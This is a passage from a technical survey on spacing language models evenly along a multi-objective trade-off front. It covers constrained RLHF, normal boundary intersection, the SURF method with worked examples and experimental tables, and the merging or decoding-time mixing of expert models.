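Few people are likely to have a utility that is an exact weighted sum of reward-model scores. For example, a user may care a lot about avoiding a few serious harms but little about making an already safe model safer. That user's utility is nonlinear in the scores, even if they could say how much they value helpfulness relative to actual harm.

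Even spacing is best justified when people choose after seeing the options. Jiang et al. and Mukherjee et al. both give this reason for covering the front. If nobody knows which point a user will want, it makes sense to limit how far that point can be from the nearest model. With six models, including one at each end, even spacing gives the smallest possible limit, 10% of the front's length. In the two-response example, evenly spaced weights give a limit of 38%.

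*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* adds that offering a choice leaves trade-offs to the decision-makers, who should be the ones to settle them. An engineer who fixes the weights in advance has to guess what they want. The guide describes two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which had to engage quickly but smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second compared policies for several utility functions and found some that were better than the first study's.

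This argument for even spacing assumes that every part of the front is equally likely to be wanted and that equal distances matter equally. A developer often knows that these assumptions don't hold. If a company will never release an assistant below a certain level of harmlessness, models below that level are wasted, so it should spread its six models over the acceptable part of the front.

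## General optimisation methods for spacing points along a front

A developer can set a floor for harmlessness, train the most helpful model that meets it, and repeat this with higher floors. Engineers call this the ε-constraint method. Like normal boundary intersection, described below, it fixes a position on the front, and that position determines the weight. Other methods choose the weights themselves, using the models trained so far to decide which weight to try next.

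### A floor on one reward

With a floor b on the second reward, the developer trains the policy π to maximise E[r₁] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[r₂] ≥ b. To cover the front, the developer first trains a model at each end to find the range of the second reward, then spaces the floors evenly within it. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026), a paper on automatic control, uses a similar even grid of limits and notes that the grid requires at least an estimate of the range.

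Evenly spaced floors on one reward space the points evenly in that reward only. On the quarter circle from the earlier examples, floors of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the second reward make the longest gap 2.8 times the shortest, compared with 1.4 times for five evenly spaced weights. The longest gap is between the last two floors, where raising the second reward from 0.75 to 1 lowers the first from about two thirds to 0.

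Training usually enforces the floor with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is never negative. The policy maximises

E[r₁] + λ(E[r₂] − b) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

while the program raises λ whenever the second reward is below the floor and lowers it whenever the reward is above. For any fixed λ this is a weighted sum. Dividing by 1 + λ shows that the first reward's weight is w = 1/(1 + λ) and the penalty's strength is β/(1 + λ). For the prompt with two possible responses and β = 0.1, a floor of 0.2 on the second reward leads to λ = 0.861, and so to w = 0.537 with a penalty strength of 0.054. The developer chooses the floor, and training finds the weight.

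The multiplier also brings back the weighted sum's main limitation. Among three models with rewards of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), a floor of 0.4 on the second reward selects the middle one, but no value of λ does. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a language model to write database queries, shows that the difference between the constrained problem and its multiplier version depends on how well the network can represent the policies. If it can represent all of them, including random mixtures, the difference disappears.

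### Constrained RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to helpfulness and harmlessness, training a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Crowdworkers compared responses and also labelled each one as safe or harmful, and the cost model learned to score safe responses below zero and harmful ones above it. Unlike an ordinary learned reward, the cost therefore has a natural zero, which makes a limit on it easier to interpret.

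Safe RLHF would ideally keep the cost of every response at or below zero, but it limits only the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee more. Nine responses with a cost of −1 can therefore offset one with a cost of 8. After three rounds of data collection and training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of a seven-billion-parameter model's responses harmful, down from 53.08%.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did, according to GPT-4. This is surprising in theory, because Safe RLHF's multiplier is also a fixed weight once it settles. Either changing the weight during training helped the model learn, or the best fixed weight was not among the seven.

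The multiplier does not always settle. While the model is too harmful, λ keeps rising, and by the time the model meets the limit, λ may be far too high. The model then becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the cycle repeats. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple objective, the product xy, where one player raises it by changing x and the other lowers it by changing y. If both take steps of 0.1 times the slope, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step. The average of their positions over all steps can still converge, but developers deploy the last model.

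Li and colleagues correct each update by extrapolating from the previous one. If the violation of the limit has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, λ changes as though the violation were already 0.1. They proved that the last policy then converges to the optimum when policies can take any form, and to a point near the optimum when the policy is a neural network. In a test with a seven-billion-parameter model, their version ended with higher helpfulness and safety scores than the ordinary one. They chose large steps to make the ordinary version unstable, so the difference may be smaller with smaller steps.

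Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the cycle by finding λ before training. They use the formula for the optimal policy, in three steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score each on both rewards. One of their examples uses 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. Find the λ that minimises D(λ) = β · E[log E_ref[exp((r₁ + λ(r₂ − b))/β)]]. The inner average is over the reference model's responses to a prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. The slope of D is the amount by which the optimal policy for that λ exceeds the floor, so at the lowest point the policy just meets it.
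3. Train one model with this λ held fixed.

The same scores work for any floor, so a developer can find the weights for six floors before training any of the six models. Huang and colleagues report that the calculation predicts the safety gains of trained models well. The calculation should become less reliable as β gets smaller, because a few rare responses then dominate the inner average, and 128 samples may not include them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses base-model samples to estimate a different front, the trade-off between one reward and the KL divergence.

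*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* expresses its floors as the probability that people prefer the model's response to one from a comparison policy. A probability is easier to interpret than a number of reward points, but suitable floors are still hard to know in advance. The algorithm therefore regularly resets each floor to a fraction of what the policy has recently achieved. This keeps the floors within reach, but the developer no longer fixes a position on the front. In a test with three objectives, its model scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. The competing method PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23, so neither dominated the other.

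Much of the later work on constrained RLHF is about guaranteeing that models meet their limits, not about spacing points along the front. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and develops a version that guarantees this with high probability. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the requirement to every policy the developer runs during training.

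### Normal boundary intersection

Das and Dennis introduced normal boundary intersection (NBI) in 1998, a year after their analysis of weighted sums. Suppose the developer has rescaled the rewards so that the two end models are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The method then works as follows:

1. Draw a straight segment between the two end models.
2. Mark evenly spaced points on it, such as (0.25, 0.75).
3. From each mark, move at right angles to the segment, raising both rewards equally, until no policy can go further.

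The last step takes each mark (t, 1 − t) and finds the largest s for which some policy earns exactly (t + s, 1 − t + s). On the quarter circle, the mark at (0.25, 0.75) gives the point (0.41, 0.91).

The points on the front are evenly spaced when projected back onto the segment. With five points on the quarter circle, the longest gap is about 1.2 times the shortest. On any front with two rewards rescaled in this way, the ratio cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41) if all the points are Pareto optimal. One reward then falls whenever the other rises, so the line between two neighbours is at most 45 degrees from the segment. Das and Dennis also proved that the method does not depend on the objectives' relative scales, although points that are nearly evenly spaced on the rescaled axes can be uneven on the original ones.

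Alfaris's MIT lecture *Multiobjective Optimization (II)* compares the methods on a small engineering problem with a convex front. With 17 points each, normal boundary intersection (NBI) produced gap lengths with a variance over a thousand times smaller than a weighted sum did, and took 1.4 times as long to compute.

On fronts with deep dents, NBI can return points that are not Pareto optimal. Suppose neither reward can exceed 1 and no policy earns more than 0.3 on both. The end models earn (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1). NBI's line through the middle of the segment between them meets the edge of the achievable set at (0.3, 0.3), which both end models dominate. In a non-convex example from Alfaris's lecture, one of the 15 points NBI returned in each of four trials was not Pareto optimal, so the lecture recommends filtering the results.

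*On the Normal Boundary Intersection Method for Generation of Efficient Front* (Shukla, 2007) avoids this by requiring the policy to earn at least t + s on the first reward and at least 1 − t + s on the second, rather than exactly those amounts. No other policy can then improve on the solution in both rewards, although one might still improve one reward without lowering the other. The revised problem has a multiplier for each reward, and dividing the multipliers by their sum gives the weights at which a weighted sum of the rewards has the same first-order conditions. In the original method, one of these weights can be negative, which is a sign that the point is not Pareto optimal.

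Dents are less of a concern for language models with two rewards, because policies that can randomise have a convex set of achievable averages. NBI then becomes much simpler, since the rescaled rewards differ by exactly 2t − 1 at the solution and the developer only needs to find the weights at which this difference reaches evenly spaced targets. If both rewards include the penalty, the difference always rises with w, so a simple search can find each weight. In the two-response example, the search finds the four intermediate weights given earlier, which space the policies evenly. Huang and colleagues' calculation could be adapted to find such weights before training, although they use it only for floors.

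With three rewards, the segment becomes a triangle, and NBI can miss part of the front even when the front has no dents. For example, if the front is an eighth of a sphere with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the point (0.71, 0.71, 0) is on its edge. Its projection onto the triangle's plane is (0.57, 0.57, −0.14), which is outside the triangle, so no mark leads to it.

### Using earlier results to choose the next weight

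Kim and de Weck's adaptive weighted sum, which Alfaris also describes, starts with a few evenly spaced weights and then works on the longest gaps:

1. Rescale the objectives, find the best solution at each starting weight, and delete near-duplicates.
2. Divide each gap by the average gap, multiply by a chosen constant and round. Leave a gap alone if the result is one or less.
3. In each remaining gap, set a floor on both rewards, slightly above the lower value of each at the gap's two ends. This confines the search to the space between the neighbours.
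4. Maximise weighted sums within those floors, using more weights for longer gaps, and repeat until every gap is short enough.

In the two-response example with six starting weights, deleting near-duplicates leaves four models. The middle gap is 2.3 times the average, so with a constant of 2, that gap gets five refinements and the others get none. The floors also let the method find points in a dent in the front. In Alfaris's non-convex example, the method returned no dominated points but took 28 to 289 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for an ordinary weighted sum.

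Optimistic linear support uses weighted sums without floors. It looks for the weight at which another model could raise the best available weighted sum by the most. On the quarter circle it proceeds like this:

1. Training at w = 0 and w = 1 gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their weighted sums, 1 − w and w, are equal at w = 0.5, where both are 0.5.
2. The highest achievable sum is a convex function of w, so at 0.5 it cannot exceed 1, the average of its values at the two ends. Another model could therefore gain up to 0.5 there, more than at any other weight.
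3. Training at 0.5 gives (0.71, 0.71). The best available sums now cross at w = 0.293 and w = 0.707, where the possible gain is 0.12.
4. Training at these two weights gives five models, and the process continues until no possible gain is large enough to matter.

These five models are exactly evenly spaced only because the front is circular. As Jiang and colleagues note, the method targets a convex coverage set, which contains a best model for every weighted sum of the rewards. On a straight front, the two ends are enough, so the method stops after its third run and may leave a large gap between them.

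UMOD optimises spacing directly. It fits a model that predicts where on the front each setting of the weights will lead, then chooses the settings that maximise the smallest distance between predicted points. It solves the problem at those settings and uses the results to improve the model. It compares distances between all pairs of points, so it also works with three or more rewards. How well the points are spaced depends on how accurate the predictions are. When the front is a surface, maximising the smallest distance also tends to push points towards the edges. With three points on a triangular front, for example, all three end up at the corners.

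Continuation methods start at one end of the front and move along it, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Equal-spacing versions adjust the step size to keep neighbouring points a fixed distance apart. The slope at the current point can be a poor guide to the next step. In the two-response example, the probability of the first response rises by only 0.0009 per unit of weight at w = 0, so a step calculated to raise it by 0.2 would be about 220, although the weight only goes up to 1. Das and Dennis add that these methods do not extend easily beyond two objectives, because the front is then a surface with no single path to follow.

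### When every solve is a training run

The engineering examples take seconds or minutes and give nearly exact answers. For a language model, each solve is a long training run with a noisy result. The table shows what each method needs for six models.

| Method | What is evenly spaced | Training runs for six models | More than two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-constraint | One reward | Six, if λ adapts during the run or is known beforehand | Yes, but a grid of six floors needs 36 runs for three rewards and 216 for four |
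| Normal boundary intersection | Projections onto the segment between the ends | Six, on the same condition for the weights | Yes, but it can miss the edges |
| Adaptive weighted sum | Nothing exactly, but it fills long gaps | A starting set, then as many as the gaps require | Needs equality constraints |
| Optimistic linear support | Nothing | Up to six, in several rounds | Yes |
| UMOD | Distances between nearest neighbours | Six per round | Yes |
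| Continuation | Distance along the front | At least six, one after another | Not easily |

The ε-constraint method has adapted best to language models. It adds one number, λ, to ordinary training and updates it over many batches, which averages out much of the noise. NBI could use the same approach and give more even coverage on a curved front, but both methods first need the models at the ends of the front. The original NBI requires a separate optimisation for each point. *On improving normal boundary intersection method for generation of Pareto frontier* tries to avoid this by obtaining a continuous front from a single optimisation, but its quasi-Newton solver is not designed for noisy training of a network with billions of parameters.

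The adaptive weighted sum is harder to use as designed, because every refinement needs two floors and therefore two multipliers. If the front is convex, the floors are unnecessary, because any point in a gap has a weight between those of its neighbours. The developer can then train at new weights between those at the ends of the longest gap.

Optimistic linear support needs exact solutions, because its upper limit on the possible gain is wrong if an earlier run stopped before reaching the optimum. The gains can also be too small to measure. In the two-response example, training at w = 0.5 raises the penalised weighted sum by 0.07 over the end models, but the standard error of that sum over 64 prompts is 0.09 if the two rewards are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. UMOD also depends on noisy results, and six runs are few for fitting a model of the front.

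Classical continuation methods often need second derivatives, which are impractical to compute in full for a large language model. Starting each run from a neighbouring model on the front is easy and can shorten training. But the runs can then no longer all happen at once, and if one model has learned to exploit a reward model, the next may inherit that behaviour.

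## SURF: choosing weights by distance along the front

SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front), a method from Jiang and colleagues, keeps ordinary weighted training and changes only how the developer chooses the weights. It relies on Φ(w), the share of the front's length that lies between the model at weight 0 and the model at weight w. Unlike the ε-constraint method and normal boundary intersection, SURF adds no constraints to the training problem, so it works with any algorithm that can maximise a weighted sum.

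### When the developer knows Φ

To divide the front into N equal steps, the developer trains one model at each of the weights

w = Φ⁻¹(n/N), for n = 0, 1, …, N

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.4) is the weight at which the models have covered 40% of the front. The targets don't have to be evenly spaced. A developer who would never release a model from the first 40% of the front can use six positions between 0.4 and 1. These positions are shares of the front's length, so the developer still has to find out which position corresponds to the lowest acceptable harmlessness score.

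Φ has an exact formula in a few simple problems, such as the quadratic one described earlier. Jiang and colleagues also estimate it for a bandit, a problem with a single situation and a fixed list of actions, much like one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. The program tries each action several times, averages each of its two rewards, puts the averages into the formula for the traversal speed and adds up the speed to get Φ. The error in Φ falls with the square root of the number of trials, so four times as many trials halve it. A simulation with noisy rewards supported this.

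The error also grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions, and a language model has far too many possible responses to try them all. But the speed formula requires only the variance of the difference between the two rewards, which a developer could estimate from a sample of responses, much as Huang and colleagues estimate multipliers before training. SURF instead estimates Φ from the models themselves while they train.

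### Estimating Φ during training

SURF alternates between training the models and correcting their weights:

1. Start with the guess Φ(w) = w, which gives evenly spaced weights.
2. Train each model briefly at its current weight, continuing from its state at the end of the previous round.
3. Measure both rewards for every model and calculate the straight-line distance between each pair of neighbours.
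4. Add up the distances from w = 0 onwards and divide by the total. The result is the measured share of the front covered at each weight.
5. Draw a smooth curve through these shares to get a measured version of Φ for all weights.
6. Mix the measured curve with the previous estimate. The measured curve counts for α and the previous estimate for 1 − α.
7. Find the weights at which the mixed curve equals 1/N, 2/N and so on, and return to step 2.

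The curve in step 5 must never fall, or one share of the front could correspond to several weights. Jiang and colleagues use a standard method called PCHIP, which joins the points with cubic curves and keeps them rising wherever the points rise.

The damping factor α limits how far the weights can move in one round. The limit helps because distances measured from partly trained models and small samples of prompts are unreliable, and because a large change in a weight leaves its model far from the new optimum. The experiments on control problems and language models used α = 0.3.

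### One update by hand

The table shows how much a single update can achieve for the prompt with two possible responses and β = 0.1. It starts from six evenly spaced weights and assumes training finds the best policy at each one. Distances are calculated from average rewards, without the KL penalty.

| Weight | Probability of the first response | Distance from the previous model | Measured share of the front | Φ after damping |
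|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.141 |
| 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.119 | 0.316 |
| 0.6 | 0.881 | 1.077 | 0.881 | 0.684 |
| 0.8 | 0.9975 | 0.165 | 0.998 | 0.859 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.003 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is 0.3 times the measured share plus 0.7 times the old estimate. In the first round, the old estimate is the weight itself, so at w = 0.4 the column is 0.3 × 0.119 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.316.

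The second model should now move to the weight where Φ equals 0.2. This lies between w = 0.2, where Φ is 0.141, and w = 0.4, where it is 0.316. With a straight line between the two points instead of a PCHIP curve, the new weight is

0.2 + 0.2 × (0.200 − 0.141) / (0.316 − 0.141) = 0.268 (from unrounded values)

The same calculation for the others gives weights of 0, 0.268, 0.446, 0.554, 0.732 and 1. Training at these weights reduces the gap ratio from 314 to about 52 and the CV from 1.43 to 0.90. A second update reduces the gap ratio to about 13.

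Without damping, the first update would give intermediate weights of 0.421, 0.474, 0.526 and 0.579, close to the ideal 0.431, 0.480, 0.520 and 0.569, and would reduce the gap ratio to 1.5. Damping only slows progress here, because the policies and measurements are exact and there are no errors to smooth out.

Noise biases the measured curve towards evenly spaced weights. The models at w = 0 and w = 0.2 are only 0.003 apart, but in the earlier example, noise from 64 prompts made even identical models appear about 0.22 apart. With that much noise, SURF would measure the first fifth of the weight range as roughly a tenth of the front instead of 0.2%, and would leave too many models there.

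The distances can be based on different scores from those used in training. In one of their small test problems, Jiang and colleagues optimise one pair of objectives but measure spacing on a differently scaled pair. A developer could likewise train on the original rewards and space the models evenly on standardised rewards, or on the scores of a separate judge.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove that SURF's estimate of Φ converges to the true one, up to a small remaining error. The theorem concerns two objectives and makes three main assumptions:

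- The objectives have the hidden strong convexity described earlier, as they do in training with a KL penalty.
- The constraints are well behaved, and the same ones bind at every weight.
- The two objectives always pull in different directions to some extent, so the traversal speed never reaches zero.

The theorem bounds a combined error. One part is the largest error in Φ at any weight. The other is the largest distance between a partly trained policy and the best policy at its weight, multiplied by a factor proportional to N because errors in all N distances can accumulate in the estimate of Φ. With α at most 0.5 and enough training in each round, the combined error is multiplied by at most 1 − α/4 per round until it reaches a floor of order 1/N². At α = 0.3, this guarantees a 7.5% reduction per round, so halving the error could take nine rounds. If training is exact, the per-round multiplier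 improves to 1 − α/2, and the developer can set α to 1.

The floor exists because a few points cannot describe a curve exactly. Straight lines between neighbouring models cut across the bends of the front, so they underestimate its length. On a quarter circle with evenly spaced models, the underestimate is 0.4% with five lines and 0.1% with ten. SURF must also estimate the shape of Φ between the measured weights. Doubling the number of gaps cuts the error limit to about a quarter. Once the estimate reaches the floor, the CV of the spacing is at most of order 1/N.

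Repeated correction matters most when the speed varies a lot. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a problem where they could change how much the speed varied while keeping the front fixed. With 25 to 40 gaps, the error of the first estimate grew roughly in proportion to their measure of this variation, but the final error hardly depended on it.

In theory, SURF takes slightly more computation than evenly spaced weights. If every training step reduces the remaining error by a fixed proportion, the total work needed to reach the same policy accuracy with N gaps grows as N(log N)² for SURF and N log N for even weights. The extra factor, log N, grows slowly and is only 2.4 times as large for 50 gaps as for five. SURF keeps the extra work this small by starting each round from the previous round's models, so it doesn't have to solve every problem precisely before moving the weights.

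The guarantee is of little use for a handful of language models, because it requires N to grow at least as fast as the 1.5th power of the ratio between the fastest and slowest traversal speeds. In the two-response example that ratio is about 3,900, so the condition would require hundreds of thousands of models, even before constants. The calculation by hand worked with six, so the condition is far stricter than necessary in that case. The theorem also assumes that training reliably moves each policy towards the best one. PPO does not guarantee this for a neural network, so the case for SURF in language models depends on experiments.

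### Tests on control problems

Jiang and colleagues compared SURF with evenly spaced weights, optimistic linear support, UMOD and merging on three standard control problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed UMOD in *Gliding over the Pareto Front with Uniform Designs* to make a limited number of solutions represent the whole front. They judge a set of solutions by its fill distance, the largest distance from any point on the front to the nearest solution. Merging trains only the two end policies and averages their parameters in different proportions. All the methods except merging had the same total number of training steps.

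The problems are Deep Sea Treasure, Fishwood and Mountain Car, the treasure, fishing and hill-climbing tasks from earlier sections. Deep Sea Treasure uses a grid with 72 open cells. In Mountain Car, the car loses points for every time step and for every push in one direction. The comparisons used 16 policies for Deep Sea Treasure, 11 for Fishwood and 6 for Mountain Car.

| Problem and measure | Even weights | Optimistic linear support | UMOD | Merging | SURF |
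|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure: hypervolume | 0.00183 | 0.00369 | 0.00385 | 0.00310 | 0.00387 |
| IGD | 0.0451 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 | 0.0068 | 0.0021 |
| CV | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Gap ratio | 17.2 | 26.9 | 2.4 | 1.04 | 1.45 |
| Fishwood: hypervolume | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| IGD | 0.0091 | 0.0096 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 | 0.0090 |
| CV | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
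| Gap ratio | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 1.12 |
| Mountain Car: hypervolume | 890 | 350 | 990 | 330 | 1,110 |
| IGD | 6.4 | 23.8 | 17.3 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| CV | 0.73 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Gap ratio | 75 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 490 | 3.8 |

The clearest gain was in Deep Sea Treasure, where SURF more than doubled the hypervolume achieved with evenly spaced weights and cut the gap ratio by a factor of almost 12. In a smaller test with six policies, many of those trained at evenly spaced weights followed nearly identical routes, while SURF's policies shifted gradually from long trips for valuable treasure to short trips for less valuable treasure.

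On Deep Sea Treasure, UMOD came close to SURF on hypervolume and IGD, but its spacing was less even and it took longer to run. Jiang and colleagues suggest that UMOD does worse when many nearby weights give almost the same policy, because its predictions then contain little information about spacing. The small difference in IGD is weak evidence for SURF, since Jiang and colleagues built the reference front from 101 of SURF's own solutions. Merging had the most even spacing, but its policies lay below the front.

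Deep Sea Treasure also nearly meets the theorem's conditions. The agent visited every open cell at each of the 1,001 weights that Jiang and colleagues checked, so policies and occupancy measures corresponded one to one. But this held only barely at one weight, where the least-visited cell received about one in 100 million of the agent's discounted visits.

In Fishwood, every method found policies on or very near the same front, so SURF could only improve the spacing.

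Mountain Car is the most relevant of the three to language models, because it involves training a neural network and the results vary between runs. Over eight runs, SURF's CV averaged 0.44 (standard deviation 0.20), while even weights averaged 0.73 (standard deviation 0.13), a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. SURF's advantage over optimistic linear support is less certain, because that method's CV averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.36. SURF's lead over UMOD in hypervolume was also small compared with the variation between runs.

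### Fronts with dents

SURF can only space out points that training can reach with some choice of weights. If a weighted sum jumps from one end of a dented front to the other, SURF measures a large distance between the two ends and moves the weights closer to the values where the jump happens, but training with those weights still returns one end or the other.

SURF can also adjust the weights of a nonlinear score, which can reach points in a dent in the front. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Tchebycheff scalarisation on two artificial fronts, a quarter circle curving inwards and a standard test front called ZDT2, using 16 weights on each. Evenly spaced weights in a weighted sum produced only the two end points. Evenly spaced Tchebycheff weights produced 16 different points, with gap ratios of 1.86 on the quarter circle and 1.66 on ZDT2. SURF reduced both ratios to 1.00 after 30 updates.

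IGD improved by only 4% on the quarter circle and 2% on ZDT2, because the original spacing was already fairly even. Each solution came from a nearly exact numerical search over a single variable, so the test shows that the updates can work with Tchebycheff weights but not how well they work when training is noisy.

Breaks in the front are also a problem for SURF. It counts the gap between two pieces as part of the front's length, so it would try to place models there. Jiang and colleagues propose measuring each piece separately but leave this to future work.

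### The test on a language model

Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on one language-model task, the Reddit summaries described earlier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 4,096 posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness. The summaries were 16 to 32 tokens long. Training used PPO with β = 0.05 and updated only a LoRA adapter.

Both methods started from the same model, trained for ten epochs (passes over the data) with equal reward weights. For the comparison set, six copies then trained for 12 more epochs, each at a different, evenly spaced weight. SURF took the four intermediate models after their fifth epoch and trained them for seven more, for the same total of 12, updating their reward weights after each epoch. It reused the two end models from the comparison set because their weights never change. SURF calculated distances from a running average of the training rewards to reduce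 noise.

The final evaluation used ten batches of 64 posts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over those batches, with the KL penalty included in both rewards.

| Measure | Merging | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.75 ± 0.30 | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |
| CV | 1.69 ± 0.26 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |
| Gap ratio | 161 ± 15 | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |

SURF roughly halved both measures of uneven spacing and raised the hypervolume by 7%. The results were almost the same without the KL penalty, where the CV fell from 0.65 to 0.29 and the gap ratio from 6.01 to 2.89, while the hypervolume rose from 4.00 to 4.24. Merging the two end models did much worse, which Jiang and colleagues attribute partly to the small model and limited training.

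The fall in CV is the strongest result. If the batches are independent, it is about five times its standard error, so the choice of evaluation posts is unlikely to explain it. The gain in hypervolume is less than twice its standard error and could be noise.

The gap ratio is harder to interpret, because SURF's standard deviation is larger than its mean. A gap ratio cannot be less than 1, so for ten batches to have this mean and standard deviation, one must have a ratio of about 18 while the other nine average about 1.2. But the average CV of ten such batches would be at most 0.27, not the reported 0.30, and the CVs would have to vary far more than the reported 0.17 for the average to come close to 0.27. The two rows therefore cannot both be plain averages over the same ten batches. Perhaps some of the central figures come from pooled scores.

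The error bars come from testing the same models on different posts, so they also leave out the variation between training runs. Training again with the same weights could produce different models. In Mountain Car, where the researchers repeated the training, the gap ratio for even weights had a standard deviation larger than its mean. Without repeated runs for the summarisers, we can't tell how much of the improvement would recur.

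The evaluation posts came from the same part of the dataset as the training posts, so the results do not show whether the spacing would stay even on new posts. This is a smaller concern when comparing two methods trained on the same data. The reward models used in training also produced the final scores, so the distances between models might change with a different judge.

The choice of baselines also limits the result. Jiang and colleagues left out UMOD and optimistic linear support because of the compute they require, although UMOD came closest to SURF in Deep Sea Treasure. They also did not test even weights on standardised rewards, which would take less compute than SURF, so the experiment does not show how much SURF improves on that method.

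In this test, SURF needs no more training per model than even weights. The four intermediate models can train in parallel within a round, but each round must finish before SURF can calculate the next weights. Because of the damping, with α = 0.3 and seven rounds, the initial guess of even spacing still contributes about a tenth of the estimate that sets the final weights.

### Three or more rewards

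With three rewards, even coverage depends on how much a small patch of weights grows or shrinks when mapped onto the front. Suppose the developer changes the first weight slightly, with the third weight making up the difference, and the model's three rewards move at a rate given by the vector a. Changing the second weight in the same way moves them at a rate b. A small square of weights then becomes a parallelogram on the front, and its area is larger than the square's by a factor of

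v = √(|a|² |b|² − (a · b)²)

Jiang and colleagues call this factor the surface-area density. The factor is 6 when a and b have lengths 2 and 3 and are at right angles. It falls to 3 when the angle between them is 30 degrees, and to zero when they point in the same direction, because changing either weight then moves the model along the same line.

With two rewards, each share of the front corresponds to exactly one weight. With three, knowing the density is not enough to choose the weights, because Φ depends on two weights and a whole curve of combinations can give the same value, so the developer cannot simply invert it. Drawing weights at random in proportion to the density would give even coverage on average, but random points cluster. If the front consists of six patches of equal area, six models with weights drawn this way would cover all six patches only 1.5% of the time.

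Estimating the density is also harder. Six models on a curve have five gaps between them, but models on a surface have neighbours in several directions, and the program must divide the surface into small pieces to measure its area. Jiang and colleagues mention several approaches, including transport maps, which rearrange one distribution of points into another. They have not developed an algorithm for three or more rewards, and their convergence theorem does not cover that case.

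For engineering problems with three objectives, Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp first find points along the boundary of the front and project them onto a flat plane. They then spread sample points evenly over the plane and discard those outside the projected boundary, which would only lead to duplicate solutions. Each remaining point sets the parameters for one optimisation. The resulting solutions can still be unevenly spaced where the front is steep. For language models, each boundary point would require another training run before the developer had any model in the middle of the front.

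## Merging or mixing separately trained models

SURF still trains a separate model for every point it places on the front. Developers can reduce the amount of training by training only one expert per reward and combining the experts to produce the points in between. They can average the experts' parameters, or keep the experts separate and combine their predictions for each token.

### Multiplying the experts' probabilities

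Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose two experts share a reference model and the same β, and each is optimal for its own reward:

π₁(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r₁(y)/β) / Z₁

π₂(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r₂(y)/β) / Z₂

Raise the first to the power w and the second to 1 − w, then multiply:

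π₁(y)^w · π₂(y)^(1−w) = π_ref(y) · exp((w r₁(y) + (1 − w) r₂(y))/β) / (Z₁^w Z₂^(1−w))

The exponents add up to one, so the reference model's probability appears once. The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so rescaling the product to make the probabilities add up to one gives π*, the target policy of weighted training at w.

The three-response example about hunting, with β = 0.5, gives these rounded probabilities at w = 0.5:

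| Response | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Rescaled product | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 84% | 5% | 40% | 45% |
| List with legal advice | 15% | 50% | 54% | 33% |
| Refusal | 0.3% | 45% | 7% | 23% |

The product column matches the earlier result of training at w = 0.5. The product favours the compromise because neither expert gives it a very low probability. The plain average is equivalent to choosing one of the two experts at random, with equal probability, to answer.

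The product at w is the same policy as the one trained at w, so it lies at the same point on the front. Multi-objective decoding therefore spaces points as unevenly as weighted training does.

The result is also exact only if each expert's probabilities are accurate even for responses it almost never writes. In the earlier two-response example with β = 0.1, the first expert should give the second response a probability of 0.005%. If training leaves it at 0.05%, the expert behaves almost identically, but the product at w = 0.5 gives the first response 24% of the time instead of 50%. Shi and colleagues' bound on the loss from imperfect experts grows in proportion to the largest error in any response's log probability, and exponentially with a limit on the experts' divergence from the reference model.

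### One token at a time

Normalizing the product over every possible response is infeasible, so multi-objective decoding works one token at a time. At each step, it raises each expert's probability for a candidate token to that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. This makes the method approximate, because a token that looks good now may lead to a point where the experts disagree.

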